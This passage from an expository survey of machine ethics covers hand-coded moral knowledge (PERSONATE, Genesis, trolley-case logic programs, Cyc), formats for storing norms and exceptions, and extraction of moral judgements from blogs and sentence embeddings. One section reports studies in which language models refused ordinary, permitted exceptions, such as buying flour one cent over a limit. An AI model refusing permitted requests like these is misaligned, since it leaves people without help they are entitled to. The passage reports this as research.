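# Learning moral knowledge at scale instead of writing it by hand

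## The problem of writing moral knowledge by hand

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that can judge actions. Such a program might read a short story and conclude that one of the characters behaved badly, or it might check its own plans before acting on them. It needs moral knowledge to do this: what people should and should not do, when those expectations no longer apply, what counts as harm, and what else the people involved could have done. In early systems, an expert wrote each rule or fact into the program, a method called hand-coding. Hand-coding works well on the stories the expert had in mind, but it is slow, and nobody can tell in advance how much more the expert will have to write for the next story. Programs could instead acquire the knowledge from existing text or from people's answers to questions. The amount of work that one small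 story takes shows why this is worth attempting.

### Norms, alternatives and events that did not happen

A norm is a statement of what people should or should not do in some kind of situation, such as "You should return what you borrow." Many norms are so ordinary that people notice them only when something breaks them. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the example of a phone assistant that reads him the weather each morning but does not understand why it should keep quiet while he is asleep. Most norms also have exceptions. If a friend lent you a kitchen knife and wants it back in the middle of a violent quarrel, you should probably keep it for now.

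An alternative is an action that someone could have taken but did not. Suppose Nadia borrowed her neighbour's ladder and kept it for a month. Her alternatives included returning it on the first Sunday and asking him for more time. An unrealised event is anything that could have happened but did not, whether or not anyone would have chosen it. A thief could have taken the ladder from Nadia's garden, or the neighbour could have fallen off the chair he used in place of the ladder. Alternatives are only one kind of unrealised event. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if Nadia had returned the ladder on Sunday, the neighbour would have cleared his gutters before the storm".

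A moral judgement is a verdict on an act or a person, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "blameworthy". The verdict on Nadia depends heavily on what she could have done and what would have happened if she had, and a full record of what she actually did that month would not settle either. She is much less to blame if she spent the month in hospital and had nobody to send, and more to blame if returning the ladder would have taken her two minutes and spared her neighbour a flooded kitchen.

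### Amy, the ball and the robot

*Character-building stories* (Holmes and Winston, 2017) describes PERSONATE, a program that reads short stories in simplified English, builds a model of each character, and answers questions about what a character would do next. In this program, an event that has not happened decides the outcome. The paper gives enough detail for a reader to count what went into the program.

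The main example is a twelve-sentence story. At the playground, Amy asks Jeff for the ball he is playing with, and he gives it to her. Teresa then steals the ball from Amy. Amy goes to the cafeteria, where she steals food and gives it to her friend Kate, who has none. On the way home, Amy passes a toy store with a robot. The program must predict what would happen if Amy wanted the robot.

In an informal survey by Holmes and Winston, most people suggested that Amy might steal the robot, since she had stolen before. The story also supports a kinder reading, since Amy stole for Kate but asked when she wanted something for herself. Holmes and Winston call this the Robin Hood reading, adopt it for the sake of argument, and set out to have a program produce it.

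The program's starting point is a pair of means-ends rules, which link a goal to an action that might achieve it.

| Rule | Goal | What must already hold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | X has Z | Y has Z | X takes Z from Y |
| Request | X has Z | Y has Z | X asks Y for Z |

PERSONATE rewrites "Amy wants the robot" as the goal "Amy has the robot" and matches that goal against the rules. This gives two possible answers, that she steals the robot or asks for it. It then applies the same rules backwards to the story to find precedents. Someone who asks for a ball presumably wants to have it, so Amy's request counts as a precedent, as does her theft in the cafeteria. Her walk home does not, because no rule connects walking with getting something. The backward step can produce false conclusions, such as that Amy stole the food because she wanted it herself, an error that Holmes and Winston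 notice and accept at this stage. So far, the program can report only that Amy may steal the robot, because she stole food, and that she may ask for it, because she asked for the ball.

To choose between the two, PERSONATE tries to fit Amy to a persona, which combines a list of methods (means-ends rules) with a list of forbidden patterns. A pattern is an arrangement of events that the program can search for in a story. Two patterns matter for Amy. "Lawbreaking" occurs whenever a character steals. "Theft for personal gain" occurs when a theft leads, through any number of steps, to the thief enjoying what they stole.

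| Persona | Methods | Forbidden pattern | Result for Amy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Theft, Request | Lawbreaking | Rejected: she stole food |
| Thief | Theft | None | Rejected: she also asks for things |
| Opportunist | Theft, Request | None | Fits, but ranks below Robin Hood |
| Robin Hood | Theft, Request | Theft for personal gain | Chosen |

Theft appears among the Conformist's methods because the list holds every method the persona has available, including any that its constraints would always block.

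Four heuristics produce the results in the right-hand column:

1. Reject a persona if the character does something that the persona forbids.
2. Reject a persona if the character has more ways of reaching a goal than the persona has.
3. Prefer a persona if the methods that the character left unused would have triggered its forbidden patterns. The more patterns avoided, the better.
4. If a choice is still necessary, prefer the persona with fewer rules and fewer constraints.

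The theft in the cafeteria rules out the Conformist, and the polite request to Jeff rules out the Thief. Everything Amy did is consistent with the two remaining personas, Robin Hood and the Opportunist, so PERSONATE looks at what she did not do. For each method she used, it looks up the other methods that serve the same goal. Amy got the ball by asking for it, but the theft rule also applied, because Jeff had the ball. If she had taken it from him, she would then have enjoyed it, and that sequence matches "theft for personal gain", which a Robin Hood would refuse to commit. PERSONATE therefore counts the unused theft in favour of Robin Hood. The Opportunist forbids nothing, so an unused method can never count in its favour.

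Robin Hood has two methods for acquiring the robot. Stealing it would trigger the forbidden pattern, so the program predicts that Amy will ask for it.

The program rules out theft only because Amy did not take the ball from Jeff, an act the story never mentions. Without heuristic 3, which relies on this avoided theft, Robin Hood and the Opportunist would tie. Heuristic 4 would then pick the Opportunist, which has the same methods but no constraint. If the program kept both personas instead, it would strike out only the methods that both forbid, and the Opportunist forbids none. Either way, the answer would include the possibility that Amy steals the robot. Without the whole episode with the ball, nothing would rule out the Thief. Heuristic 4 would favour it as the simplest persona, and its only method is theft.

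Amy's request is still thin evidence about a child's principles. She might have had no principle against stealing and asked only because Jeff looked generous or was bigger than she was, and PERSONATE has no rule for either possibility. Holmes and Winston claim only that a character in her position *may* have avoided the theft on principle. They also acknowledge that the heuristics handle one case poorly. If the question is about Teresa, who stole the ball for herself, the program rejects the Conformist and Robin Hood, but nothing in the story separates the Thief from the Opportunist. Heuristic 4 would then label her a Thief, which they call potentially undesirable.

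### What went in by hand

Holmes and Winston supplied twelve items of knowledge for Amy's twelve-sentence story: two means-ends rules, four personas, two forbidden patterns and four heuristics. The heuristics are general and could serve other stories unchanged, so the count overstates the work needed for each story. But it also leaves out background knowledge that Holmes and Winston do not list. The theft rule is about taking and the patterns are about stealing, so something has to connect the two words. "Theft for personal gain" ends in enjoyment, while the story says only that Amy plays with the ball, so another piece of knowledge has to connect playing with enjoyment. Holmes and Winston had also written personas that PERSONATE skips when the question is about acquiring things, including a Macbeth persona whose method for becoming king is to kill the king.

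They fixed the list of personas in the program and suggest that a later version might distil such archetypes from stories it had already read. They say they "do not address" what they call the learning problem, which is how a program could discover new methods and constraints. They also do not assume that moving to hundreds of unseen stories and dozens of personas would be easy engineering.

PERSONATE gets its background knowledge from Genesis, the story-understanding system it is built on. Winston and Holmes (2018) explain how Genesis works in *The Genesis Enterprise*. A person types common-sense rules in plain English, and a parser translates them into a formal language. There are seven kinds of rule. A deduction rule always adds its conclusion, such as "If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead". An explanation rule, such as "If X angers Y, Y may kill X", connects two events only when the story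 contains both and gives no cause for the later one. An enablement rule adds a prerequisite, so that a stabbing implies a knife. A censor rule blocks a conclusion that would otherwise be drawn, such as a dead person becoming unhappy. The other three supply missing causes in other ways, one of them by linking two events that are adjacent in the text. Genesis uses the rules to add events and causal links to the story, then searches the result for patterns. Revenge, for example, is a chain of causes that runs from X harming Y to Y harming X, and Genesis can find it in a story that never uses the word.

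Winston and Holmes ran Genesis on a gangster version of *Macbeth* that had 35 explicit elements. They loaded 60 rules and 15 patterns, and Genesis used these to infer 32 more elements and find nine instances of patterns. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston, 2014) shows a similar run on a summary of the play itself, with 39 rules and 14 patterns for a story of 43 explicit elements. In both runs the hand-written items outnumbered the story's explicit elements, by 75 to 35 in the first and 53 to 43 in the second.

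Winston and Holmes describe their method in the heading "We are our own knowledge engineers". They worked from specific cases. When Genesis first processed the *Macbeth* summary, it found no revenge, which puzzled them until they saw that nothing connected Macduff's anger with his killing of Macbeth. The rule about anger and killing supplied that connection, and it was a kind of rule they had not known they would need.

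A fair argument for hand-coding is that rules carry over from one story to another. The rule that harm causes anger applies to both *Macbeth* and an account of the 2007 cyber conflict between Estonia and Russia. Winston reports that the civil war in Congo then raised no new difficulties in a retrieval experiment. So each new story probably takes less work as the stock of rules grows, at least among stories of conflict. Whether this holds for other kinds of story is less clear. When the Genesis group turned to creation myths of the Crow people, it had to add a new kind of causal link for events that the myths describe as beyond understanding. Neither publication measures how many new rules an unfamiliar kind of story requires, which one would want to know before concluding that hand-coding can work at scale.

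The rules also reflect somebody's point of view. Winston ran the cyber conflict through Genesis twice, and it classified the attack as misguided revenge for a reader friendly to Estonia and as teaching Estonia a lesson for a reader friendly to Russia. Whoever writes moral knowledge by hand chooses whose morals to include, and that choice is easy to overlook when the rules are added one story at a time.

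Holmes extended this work to moral judgement. His master's thesis, *Story-enabled hypothetical reasoning* (2017), used Genesis to judge actions in terms of moral alternatives, with one program for what-if questions and another for comparing two stories. His doctoral dissertation, *Computing moral hypotheticals* (2021), starts from the observation that people forgive harms that prevent greater harms, excuse bad outcomes when all the others seem worse, and condemn inaction when a good action was within reach. In each case, they are comparing what happened with something that did not. Holmes built a system that reads short stories and computes these comparisons. He also identifies the specialised knowledge that readers use to decide which alternatives to consider, and shows how to connect abstract knowledge about harms with the details of a particular story.

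The dissertation's system compares outcomes by their harmful components, without assigning numbers to them. Holmes argues that many outcomes are incomparable, as they are in real life. His demonstrations cover a much wider range than Amy's story, including escalating revenge, a punishment that is too light, harm done to prevent harm, self-defence, and a dilemma that a counterfactual resolves. Handling these cases takes varied knowledge, since knowing what a person under attack could have done instead doesn't help decide whether a punishment was too light.

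### One program for each trolley

Ari Saptawijaya and Luís Moniz Pereira also depend on hand-written cases, though they work in a quite different tradition, logic programming. A logic programmer writes down facts and if-then rules, and a general-purpose engine derives what follows from them. Their test cases come from moral philosophy. In the best known, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people accept the first and reject the second.

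Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, encode the doctrine of double effect, which explains the difference. The doctrine can permit harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means to it. One of their tests is counterfactual: a harm is a means if the good result would not have occurred without it. On the footbridge the harm is a means, because the man's body stops the trolley, but on the side track it is a side effect, because diverting the trolley saves the five whether or not anyone is standing there.

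*Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, a shorter summary of the work, states that each trolley case "is modeled individually". The modeller also lists the available decisions by hand. One constraint then eliminates any decision that involves intentional killing, and a preference rule picks the remaining decision with the better consequences, judged for example by the number of deaths. The constraint is less general than it looks, because what counts as intentional killing depends on rules written for the case in question, and on whether the modeller wants double effect or a more permissive relative, the doctrine of triple effect. Triple effect distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur.

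Small changes in a case can therefore require new modelling. In the Loop case, the side track bends back towards the five, and a heavy man already sitting on it will stop the trolley. The doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley, while the doctrine of triple effect permits it. In the Loop-Push case, the looping track is empty at first and someone has to push the man onto it, so both doctrines forbid the rescue. The only physical difference is where the man starts, but a program with rules for Loop alone has no rules about pushing.

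These programs give the same verdicts on the trolley cases as most respondents in published surveys. Saptawijaya and Pereira set out to reproduce known judgements, so the agreement shows only that logic programs can express such judgements, which was their stated aim. It does not show how a program would handle a case that nobody had encoded for it.

They also give an example that shows how much detail was written by hand. A robot must rescue a princess from a castle guarded by a giant spider and a human ninja. The program contains the fact that the ninja is human, a survival value of 0.4 for fighting the spider and 0.7 for fighting the ninja, and a rule that survival requires a value above 0.6. With a utilitarian rule switched on, the robot fights the ninja. The princess objects to killing a human and imposes a rule against it, which leaves the robot with no acceptable plan. She then adds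 a "knight" rule that it must save her at any risk, and the robot fights the spider and dies. The example shows clearly how a new norm can override an old one, but the modellers supplied every option, number and norm in it, and they acknowledge that their work covers only a few moral issues.

### Cyc and the scale of common sense

All of these projects were small, so hand-coding may only have lacked enough people. Cyc is a test of that possibility. The project began in 1984 with the aim of writing down general common sense, most of it not moral, in a form that a computer can reason with. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) estimated the effort up to that point at a person-century. The project had by then produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million handcrafted axioms, from which the system had inferred millions more. That is a fast rate of some 10,000 axioms per person per year, or around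 forty each working day. The knowledge base has since grown to more than 20 million assertions, and estimates of the total labour range from over a thousand to two thousand person-years.

Cyc shows that people can write very large amounts of common sense by hand, but not that they can ever finish. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company behind Cyc was moving into commercial uses after a very long gestation. Cyc's general knowledge helped in a search for insider trading, where it picked out two people who had once sat next to each other, partly by inferring that people who sit together know each other. But the company still had to interview subject-matter experts and go through documents to get the specialist knowledge for each new application.

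Lenat's examples also explain why the project did not rely on existing books. You have to be awake to eat. You cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He argues that such statements are unlikely to appear in print, even in children's encyclopedias, because authors assume that every reader already knows them. A program that learns from text will lack the same information, and it is likely to find even less about events that could have happened but didn't, because a writer who says that Amy asked for the ball has little reason to add that she could have grabbed it.

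Replacing the hand-written parts of a program such as PERSONATE therefore requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is moral judgements and the norms behind them. For example, stealing for your own enjoyment is wrong, but many people judge a theft less harshly when it feeds a hungry friend. The second is events that could have happened but didn't, and their consequences. For example, Amy could have taken the ball from Jeff, and she would then have had her game while he went without.

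## Choosing the form in which to store moral knowledge

Before collecting moral knowledge automatically, a builder has to decide what form each item will take. Some forms are easy to fill from text but hard to reason with. The choice also affects how quickly someone can correct a mistake, which in some forms may be almost impossible to find.

Suppose Nadia's neighbour keeps his ladder in an open garden. One Sunday she takes it without asking, because she wants to clean her gutters. A week later the house opposite catches fire with a child at an upstairs window, and she again takes the ladder without asking. Most people would say she should have asked before cleaning her gutters but did the right thing in the fire.

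### One case in four forms

| Form | Ordinary Sunday | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | `wrong(take(X, Z))` if `owns(Y, Z)` and not `agrees(Y)` | `permissible(take(X, Z))` if `needed_to_save_life(Z)`; this rule overrides the other |
| Rule of thumb | "You shouldn't take your neighbour's things without asking." | "It's fine to take a ladder without asking if someone's life depends on it." |
| Frame | Setting: garden. Role: neighbour. Behaviour: taking a ladder without asking. Label: unexpected | The same, plus Environment: a house nearby is on fire. Label: okay |
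| Judged case | "Nadia took her neighbour's ladder without asking, to clean her gutters." Verdict: wrong | "Nadia took her neighbour's ladder without asking, to reach a child in a burning house." Verdict: permissible |

The capital letters in the logical rule are variables, so the same rule covers a bicycle or a wheelbarrow. A program can chain such rules together without help, and if a verdict looks wrong, you can trace it to the line that produced it and change that line. Getting the rules is the hard part, because "without asking" has to become the absence of `agrees`, and every other rule about consent must use the same term, or the program cannot chain them. Language models can now do some of this translation. *LOGicalThought* (2025) describes a system whose language model writes only the rules that a given question needs, along with statements about which rule overrides which.

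Rules of thumb are much easier to obtain, since people already talk this way, and anyone can check one by reading it. Correcting one is easy too, but the same mistake may remain in twenty other wordings. When two rules apply at once, as they do to Nadia on the day of the fire, a program that has only the sentences has no way to choose between them.

A frame is a form with fixed slots. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) stores about 155,000 norms in frames, with slots for the setting, the environment, and each person's role, attributes and other behaviour. Annotators received a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and described circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They used 2.63 conditions per norm on average, and about 94% of the conditions fitted the slots. Slots make a large collection easy to search. For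 example, 24% of the norms involve attributes such as gender, religion or nationality, and a builder worried about prejudice can pull out those norms and review them.

The slots in a frame can't always be judged separately. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Frames also take a lot of work to fill. Ziems and colleagues wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial tasks before they let annotators start the main work. Even so, when other people checked a sample of the finished collection, they judged only 55% of the situations correct, compared with 61% of the situations that a version of GPT-3 produced. Ziems and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in background. For example, one annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at the New Year, and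 another did not.

The labels are also a problem for anyone who wants moral judgements, because "unexpected" covers both what people forbid and what they rarely do, and "expected" covers both duty and habit. Ziems and colleagues chose these words because they wanted to describe behaviour, not give advice.

People can easily supply judged cases because they can give a verdict without knowing their reasons for it. A case also keeps details that nobody thought to make a slot for. You can read each case, but no principle is written down, so the program has to work out whether a new situation is more like the fire or the gutters. If Nadia takes a hose to put out a burning bin, it is unclear which case is closer. Changing the verdict on one case may also have little effect, because a hundred similar cases still support the old verdict.

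*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 implemented systems and describes the usual division of the field into top-down approaches, which start from rules or a theory, bottom-up approaches, which learn from examples, and hybrids. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) argues that both rules and examples handle exceptions poorly, because a written rule is too general for the unusual case and learning from examples fails when an exception looks very different from anything in the training data.

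### Why a list of exceptions has no natural end

The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds by default, but further information can cancel it. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. The usual way to allow for exceptions is to label the rules and state which one takes priority. In an example from *LOGicalThought*, birds eat worms, penguins do not, and the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. The fire rule in the table overrides the ordinary rule about property in the same way.

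Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, let people add exceptions as they think of them. Their program starts from a default for acts that nobody has mentioned, which can be "forbidden" for sensitive matters or "permitted" for ordinary ones such as walking. When the default is "forbidden", it settles conflicts as follows:

- A permission makes an exception to a broader ban that came earlier.
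- A ban that comes later and is at least as broad cancels the permission entirely.
- A narrower ban makes an exception to a permission, whichever came first.

Olson and colleagues proved that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. They also tested the rules in SocialBot, a program that reveals a user's likes and dislikes only when that user's stated wishes allow it. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. They acknowledge that this test is narrow, since the dialogues involve a single kind of action. The method also assumes that the program already has background knowledge of which acts are cases of others, for instance that telling someone about a prescription is sharing a medical record.

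The rules produce an odd result in the ladder case. Suppose the neighbour tells Nadia never to take his things, and later adds that she may take the ladder if there is a fire. The permission holds. Then he loses a rake and says, "Don't take anything from my garden." Because this ban is later and broader, it cancels the permission, and Nadia may no longer take the ladder even to save a child, which is almost certainly not what he meant. Olson and colleagues accept that people's beliefs have to be estimated from what they say.

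Someone also has to state each exception, and the list is never complete. Nadia may take the ladder in a fire, unless the neighbour is using it to reach his own daughter. If he is only using it to pick apples, she may still take it. Awad and colleagues give similar examples about queues. In a deli, a customer who has dropped her spoon can probably go to the front for another one, and so can someone who wants a glass of tap water. Someone who wants a soda cannot, although serving it might take no longer than serving the water. Most people can answer these questions at once without ever having thought about spoons in queues, so they are probably not consulting a list.

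### Two attempts to capture exceptions

If people do not use a list, they may work out exceptions from the rule's purpose and what is at stake. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could do the same. They assembled 148 short cases from psychology experiments on three rules: no cutting in line (66 cases), no interfering with other people's property (54), and no "cannonballing" into the pool at an imaginary summer camp (28). The cases for each rule vary in who benefits, who suffers, and whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose.

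In the property cases, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property. When the stranger offers Hank $100 to break all the neighbour's windows, 3% of participants find it acceptable for Hank to do so. When the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter, 87% find it acceptable.

Jin and colleagues then wrote a sequence of questions for InstructGPT, a language model of the time. The model had to state the rule's purpose and work out who would gain and lose before giving a verdict. They called this method MoralCoT and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed exceptions and wrongly granted ones.

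| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.4 | 48.8% |
| Always "no" | 46.0 | 60.8% |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 53.9 | 64.4% |
| Delphi++, a model trained on moral judgements | 58.3 | 62.2% |
| MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% |

MoralCoT did best, but it was only about five percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "no". Most of its improvement came from the queue cases. On the property cases, which are the closest to Nadia's ladder, its F1 was 70.7, against 70.6 for always answering "no". Jin and colleagues also found that InstructGPT did worse than chance on questions about the purpose of a rule, and that its accounts of gains and losses left out 39% of the people affected. So the experiment gives some support to reasoning from purposes, but the model was poor at the individual steps.

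In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to collect exceptions in bulk. Each item consists of an everyday action, a circumstance that makes it more or less acceptable, and a reason why. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to burn out of control there. The researchers object that NormBank's fixed slots fragment the context, so they store circumstances as free text.

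Rao and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 212,000 circumstances with reasons, then filtered out the poor ones with a second model trained on human ratings, which left 85,000. They trained a much smaller model on these, used it to write new items, filtered those for quality and repetition, and trained it again on the ones they kept. After two such rounds, they had 578,000 circumstances for 115,000 actions. Human raters accepted 85.9% of the circumstances in a sample of 1,000, and 98.5% of the reasons.

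That is a good rate for automatic collection, but if the sample is representative, about 80,000 of the circumstances are faulty. Some are trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship", and others shift the judgement in the wrong direction. Rao and colleagues also warn of a Western bias that probably comes from GPT-3. The format itself also leaves out information that a program needs to reach verdicts. An item records that a fire makes taking the ladder *more* acceptable, but not whether taking it is then acceptable, or how the judgement changes if the neighbour needs the ladder too.

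More recent studies have tested whether language models act on exceptions. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and a range of models ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of the people would buy it, while the models nearly always refused. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

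*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. A builder therefore cannot assume that a system able to describe an exception will apply it.

### Leaving the knowledge in a language model

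These experiments raise the possibility of not storing moral knowledge explicitly. A language model already contains a great deal of it, spread over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The builder then doesn't have to choose a format or match up predicates, and can describe a new situation in ordinary English.

Teaching the model can also take few examples. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's decisions and measured the average gap between its refusal rate and theirs. The gap was 42.6 percentage points before training, 29.3 after training on yes-or-no answers, and 15.9 after training on 50 written explanations per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did slightly better with yes-or-no answers. Training on one scenario also brought both models closer to people on other scenarios.

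This transfer is useful if you want the model to be more flexible in general, but it makes a single mistake hard to correct. There is no line to edit, so you have to correct the mistake by training, and training the model to accept the return of a torn shirt may also change what it does about flour and delivery distances. You can find out only by testing.

Moral knowledge stored in a model is also harder to inspect, because asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for reading a rule. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge the flour by its consequences, it still refused, and its stated reason was that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. A model's verdicts can also depend on wording. In the bathroom-queue cases, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the similarity of two descriptions and the similarity of InstructGPT's verdicts on them, although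 the correlation over all the cases was only 0.19.

Builders can also mix the two approaches by keeping explicit items and using a language model to apply them. Ziems and colleagues trained a small language model on NormBank, and it predicted the right label for new pairs of setting and behaviour 75% of the time. People can still read and correct the items, but not the step that matches them to new cases.

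### What an item needs if a program is to compute alternatives

In the table above, none of the ladder entries lists what Nadia could have done instead. PERSONATE's means-ends rules did supply options, but only for getting hold of things. Awad and colleagues propose a format that comes closer, the conditional preference network, which stores comparisons such as "if meat is served, red wine is better than white". For the ladder, an entry might be "if nobody is in danger, asking first is better than just taking it". This names the alternative, but not what would follow from it. To work that out, a program needs four things:

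- Agent: who is acting, what she knows and what she is able to do. Nadia can ask the owner only if she knows whose ladder it is.
- Options: the actions open to her, including the one she took and doing nothing. On the Sunday she could have knocked on the neighbour's door, phoned him or waited until the evening.
- Consequences: what each option leads to, for everyone it affects. Asking on the Sunday costs Nadia two minutes. If she has to go and look for the neighbour during the fire, the delay may cost the child's life.
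- Conditions: what must be true for an option to be available and to have those consequences. Knocking works only if he is at home, and the ladder helps only if it reaches the window.

With all four, a program can work out some exceptions that nobody wrote down. For example, if the neighbour is standing beside the ladder when the fire starts, asking him takes a second, so the fire is no longer a reason to skip asking.

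## Extracting moral judgements from existing text

Extraction means using a program to turn statements in text into stored items of knowledge. People have already written a great deal about what others did to them and how they felt about it, so a builder who can extract moral knowledge from that writing doesn't have to pay anyone to produce it. This is difficult because writers seldom state a norm outright. A blogger whose neighbour took her ladder is more likely to write that she has stopped speaking to him than that people should ask before taking things, so the program has to infer the norm from her reaction.

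### From a blog post to a norm

Suppose a blogger writes, "If you take your neighbour's ladder without asking, he'll be furious. Mine was." A program needs six steps to turn this into a norm, and each of them can go wrong:

1. Select the texts. The builder chooses blogs, news, children's stories or something else, and so chooses whose morals the program will learn. All of these sources favour events that somebody found worth writing about.
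2. Find the passages that matter. The program can look for words such as "steal" or "furious". It will then miss a theft that the writer describes without either word, and it will pick up someone who stole a glance.
3. Identify who did what to whom. In the post, the blogger takes a ladder from a neighbour. Writers often leave one of the parties out, or use a "he" that could refer to two different men.
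4. Infer the verdict. The neighbour's anger suggests that taking the ladder was wrong. But a motorist may be just as furious with a traffic warden who has done nothing wrong.
5. Generalise. "Ladder" should become something like "other people's belongings", while "without asking" has to stay. If the program drops "without asking", it learns a norm against borrowing.
6. Merge duplicates and conflicts. A hundred posts with the same complaint should yield one norm. A post that praises someone for grabbing a ladder in a fire should yield an exception, but a program that averages the verdicts will only become slightly less sure that taking ladders is wrong.

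Researchers have tried very different ways of inferring the verdict, and none of the systems below carries out all six steps unaided.

### Verdicts from what happened next

One approach is to infer moral judgements from the consequences people report. If bloggers who mention an act then mention arrest and shame, people probably think the act is wrong. *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners* (Rzepka and Araki, 2015) describes a program that searches for such reports in a 5.5-billion-word collection of Japanese blogs.

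Given a phrase such as "stealing a car", the program puts the verb into 15 conditional forms, roughly equivalent to "if you steal a car" or "when he stole a car". It fetches up to 100 snippets for each form and searches them for only 258 keywords, divided into two lists. One list covers emotions, such as joy, fear and shame, and the other covers social consequences in opposed pairs, such as praise and scolding, or reward and punishment. The program then counts the positive and negative matches. In the standard setting, it labels an act good if more than two-thirds of the matches are positive, bad if fewer than one-third are, and ambiguous otherwise. For example, if 3 matches are positive and 17 are negative, the positive share is 15% and the program labels the act bad.

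A keyword counts only if it comes after the act. Otherwise, a sentence about a man who was unhappy for years until he married a nice girl would count against marriage. The program also skips keywords in negated phrases and ignores repeated sentences.

Rzepka and Araki compared the program's judgements with those of seven Japanese students, who had rated 68 acts on a scale from −5 to +5. The program's F-score was 0.445 out of 1, slightly lower than the previous version's 0.467. But the number of acts that the program called good and the students called bad, or the reverse, fell from six to two.

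Both errors were new, since the program now judged the earlier six acts correctly or came close. It misjudged "preventing conception" because most of the bloggers who described the consequences were writing about their pets. It misjudged "preventing a war" largely because of one sentence, whose writer argued that telling children "war is a misery" and "war is a tragedy" is not enough. "Misery" and "tragedy" describe war, but the program counted them as consequences of preventing it. Rzepka and Araki suggest ignoring sentences with quotations for now. This would have avoided the mistake, but it would also leave the program with less evidence, and it already had too little. For example, none of the sentences it found for "killing a president" contained a keyword.

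Irony causes similar errors. If a blogger writes, "Take my ladder without asking and I'll be overjoyed, obviously," a program that counts keywords will record joy. Rzepka and Araki list irony among the known weaknesses of this kind of analysis. Their program replaces emoticons with full stops because Japanese bloggers often end sentences with them, and this probably removes some clues that a writer was joking.

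A program that skipped the keywords and treated frequently mentioned acts as acceptable would fail, because the number of mentions depends on how interesting an act is to write about, and people write about acts they condemn as readily as acts they approve of. In an earlier version by Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013), the conditional form that produced the most matches yielded 70 blog hits for "driving a car", 61 for "killing a man" and 4 for "stealing something". Bloggers drive far more often than they kill, but they rarely write about an ordinary drive.

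The earlier version also shows that more careful searches find consequences for fewer acts. When Komuda and colleagues moved from a web search engine to the blog collection, searches using the conditional forms found consequences for only 6 of their 69 acts. They found more by cutting each verb to its stem, but this dropped the "if" and with it some of the evidence that one event led to the other. Even so, on the acts covered by both sources, verdicts based on the blogs were 25 percentage points more accurate than those based on the web as a whole.

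### Verdicts from similar sentences

*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network instead of searching for particular passages. The network, already trained on forums, news pages, Wikipedia and other text, converts any sentence into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Freethink's *"Moral Machine" picks up on human ethics*, Turan compares these embeddings to a map on which "kill" and "murder" are adjacent cities and "love" is far away.

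The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, q) = (a · q) / (|a| |q|)

It equals 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To compare two answers, *a* and *b*, to a question *q*, the Moral Choice Machine subtracts one similarity from the other:

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

A positive result means the question is closer to answer *a*. For the question "What is good behavior?", the similarity is 0.29 for "Love your parents" and 0.10 for "Rob a bank". The bias is 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.19, in favour of loving your parents. Only the difference matters, since the similarity between "What to put in the toaster?" and "My hamster" is 0.39, higher than both of those similarities.

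Schramowski and colleagues score an act by inserting it into ten questions, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". For each question, they subtract its similarity to the "no" answer from its similarity to the "yes" answer, then average the ten results.

| Act | Score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 |
| Kill time | 0.009 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Be vegetarian | −0.046 |
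| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Marry a man | −0.047 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

The method separates killing time from killing people, which a program that looked only at the verb could not do. But it gives marrying a man the same score as killing people, and gives eating animal products a worse one. Schramowski and colleagues accept that comparisons between unrelated acts are questionable, and consider the method better suited to comparing versions of the same act. Even there, it rates harming strangers as more acceptable than harming animals.

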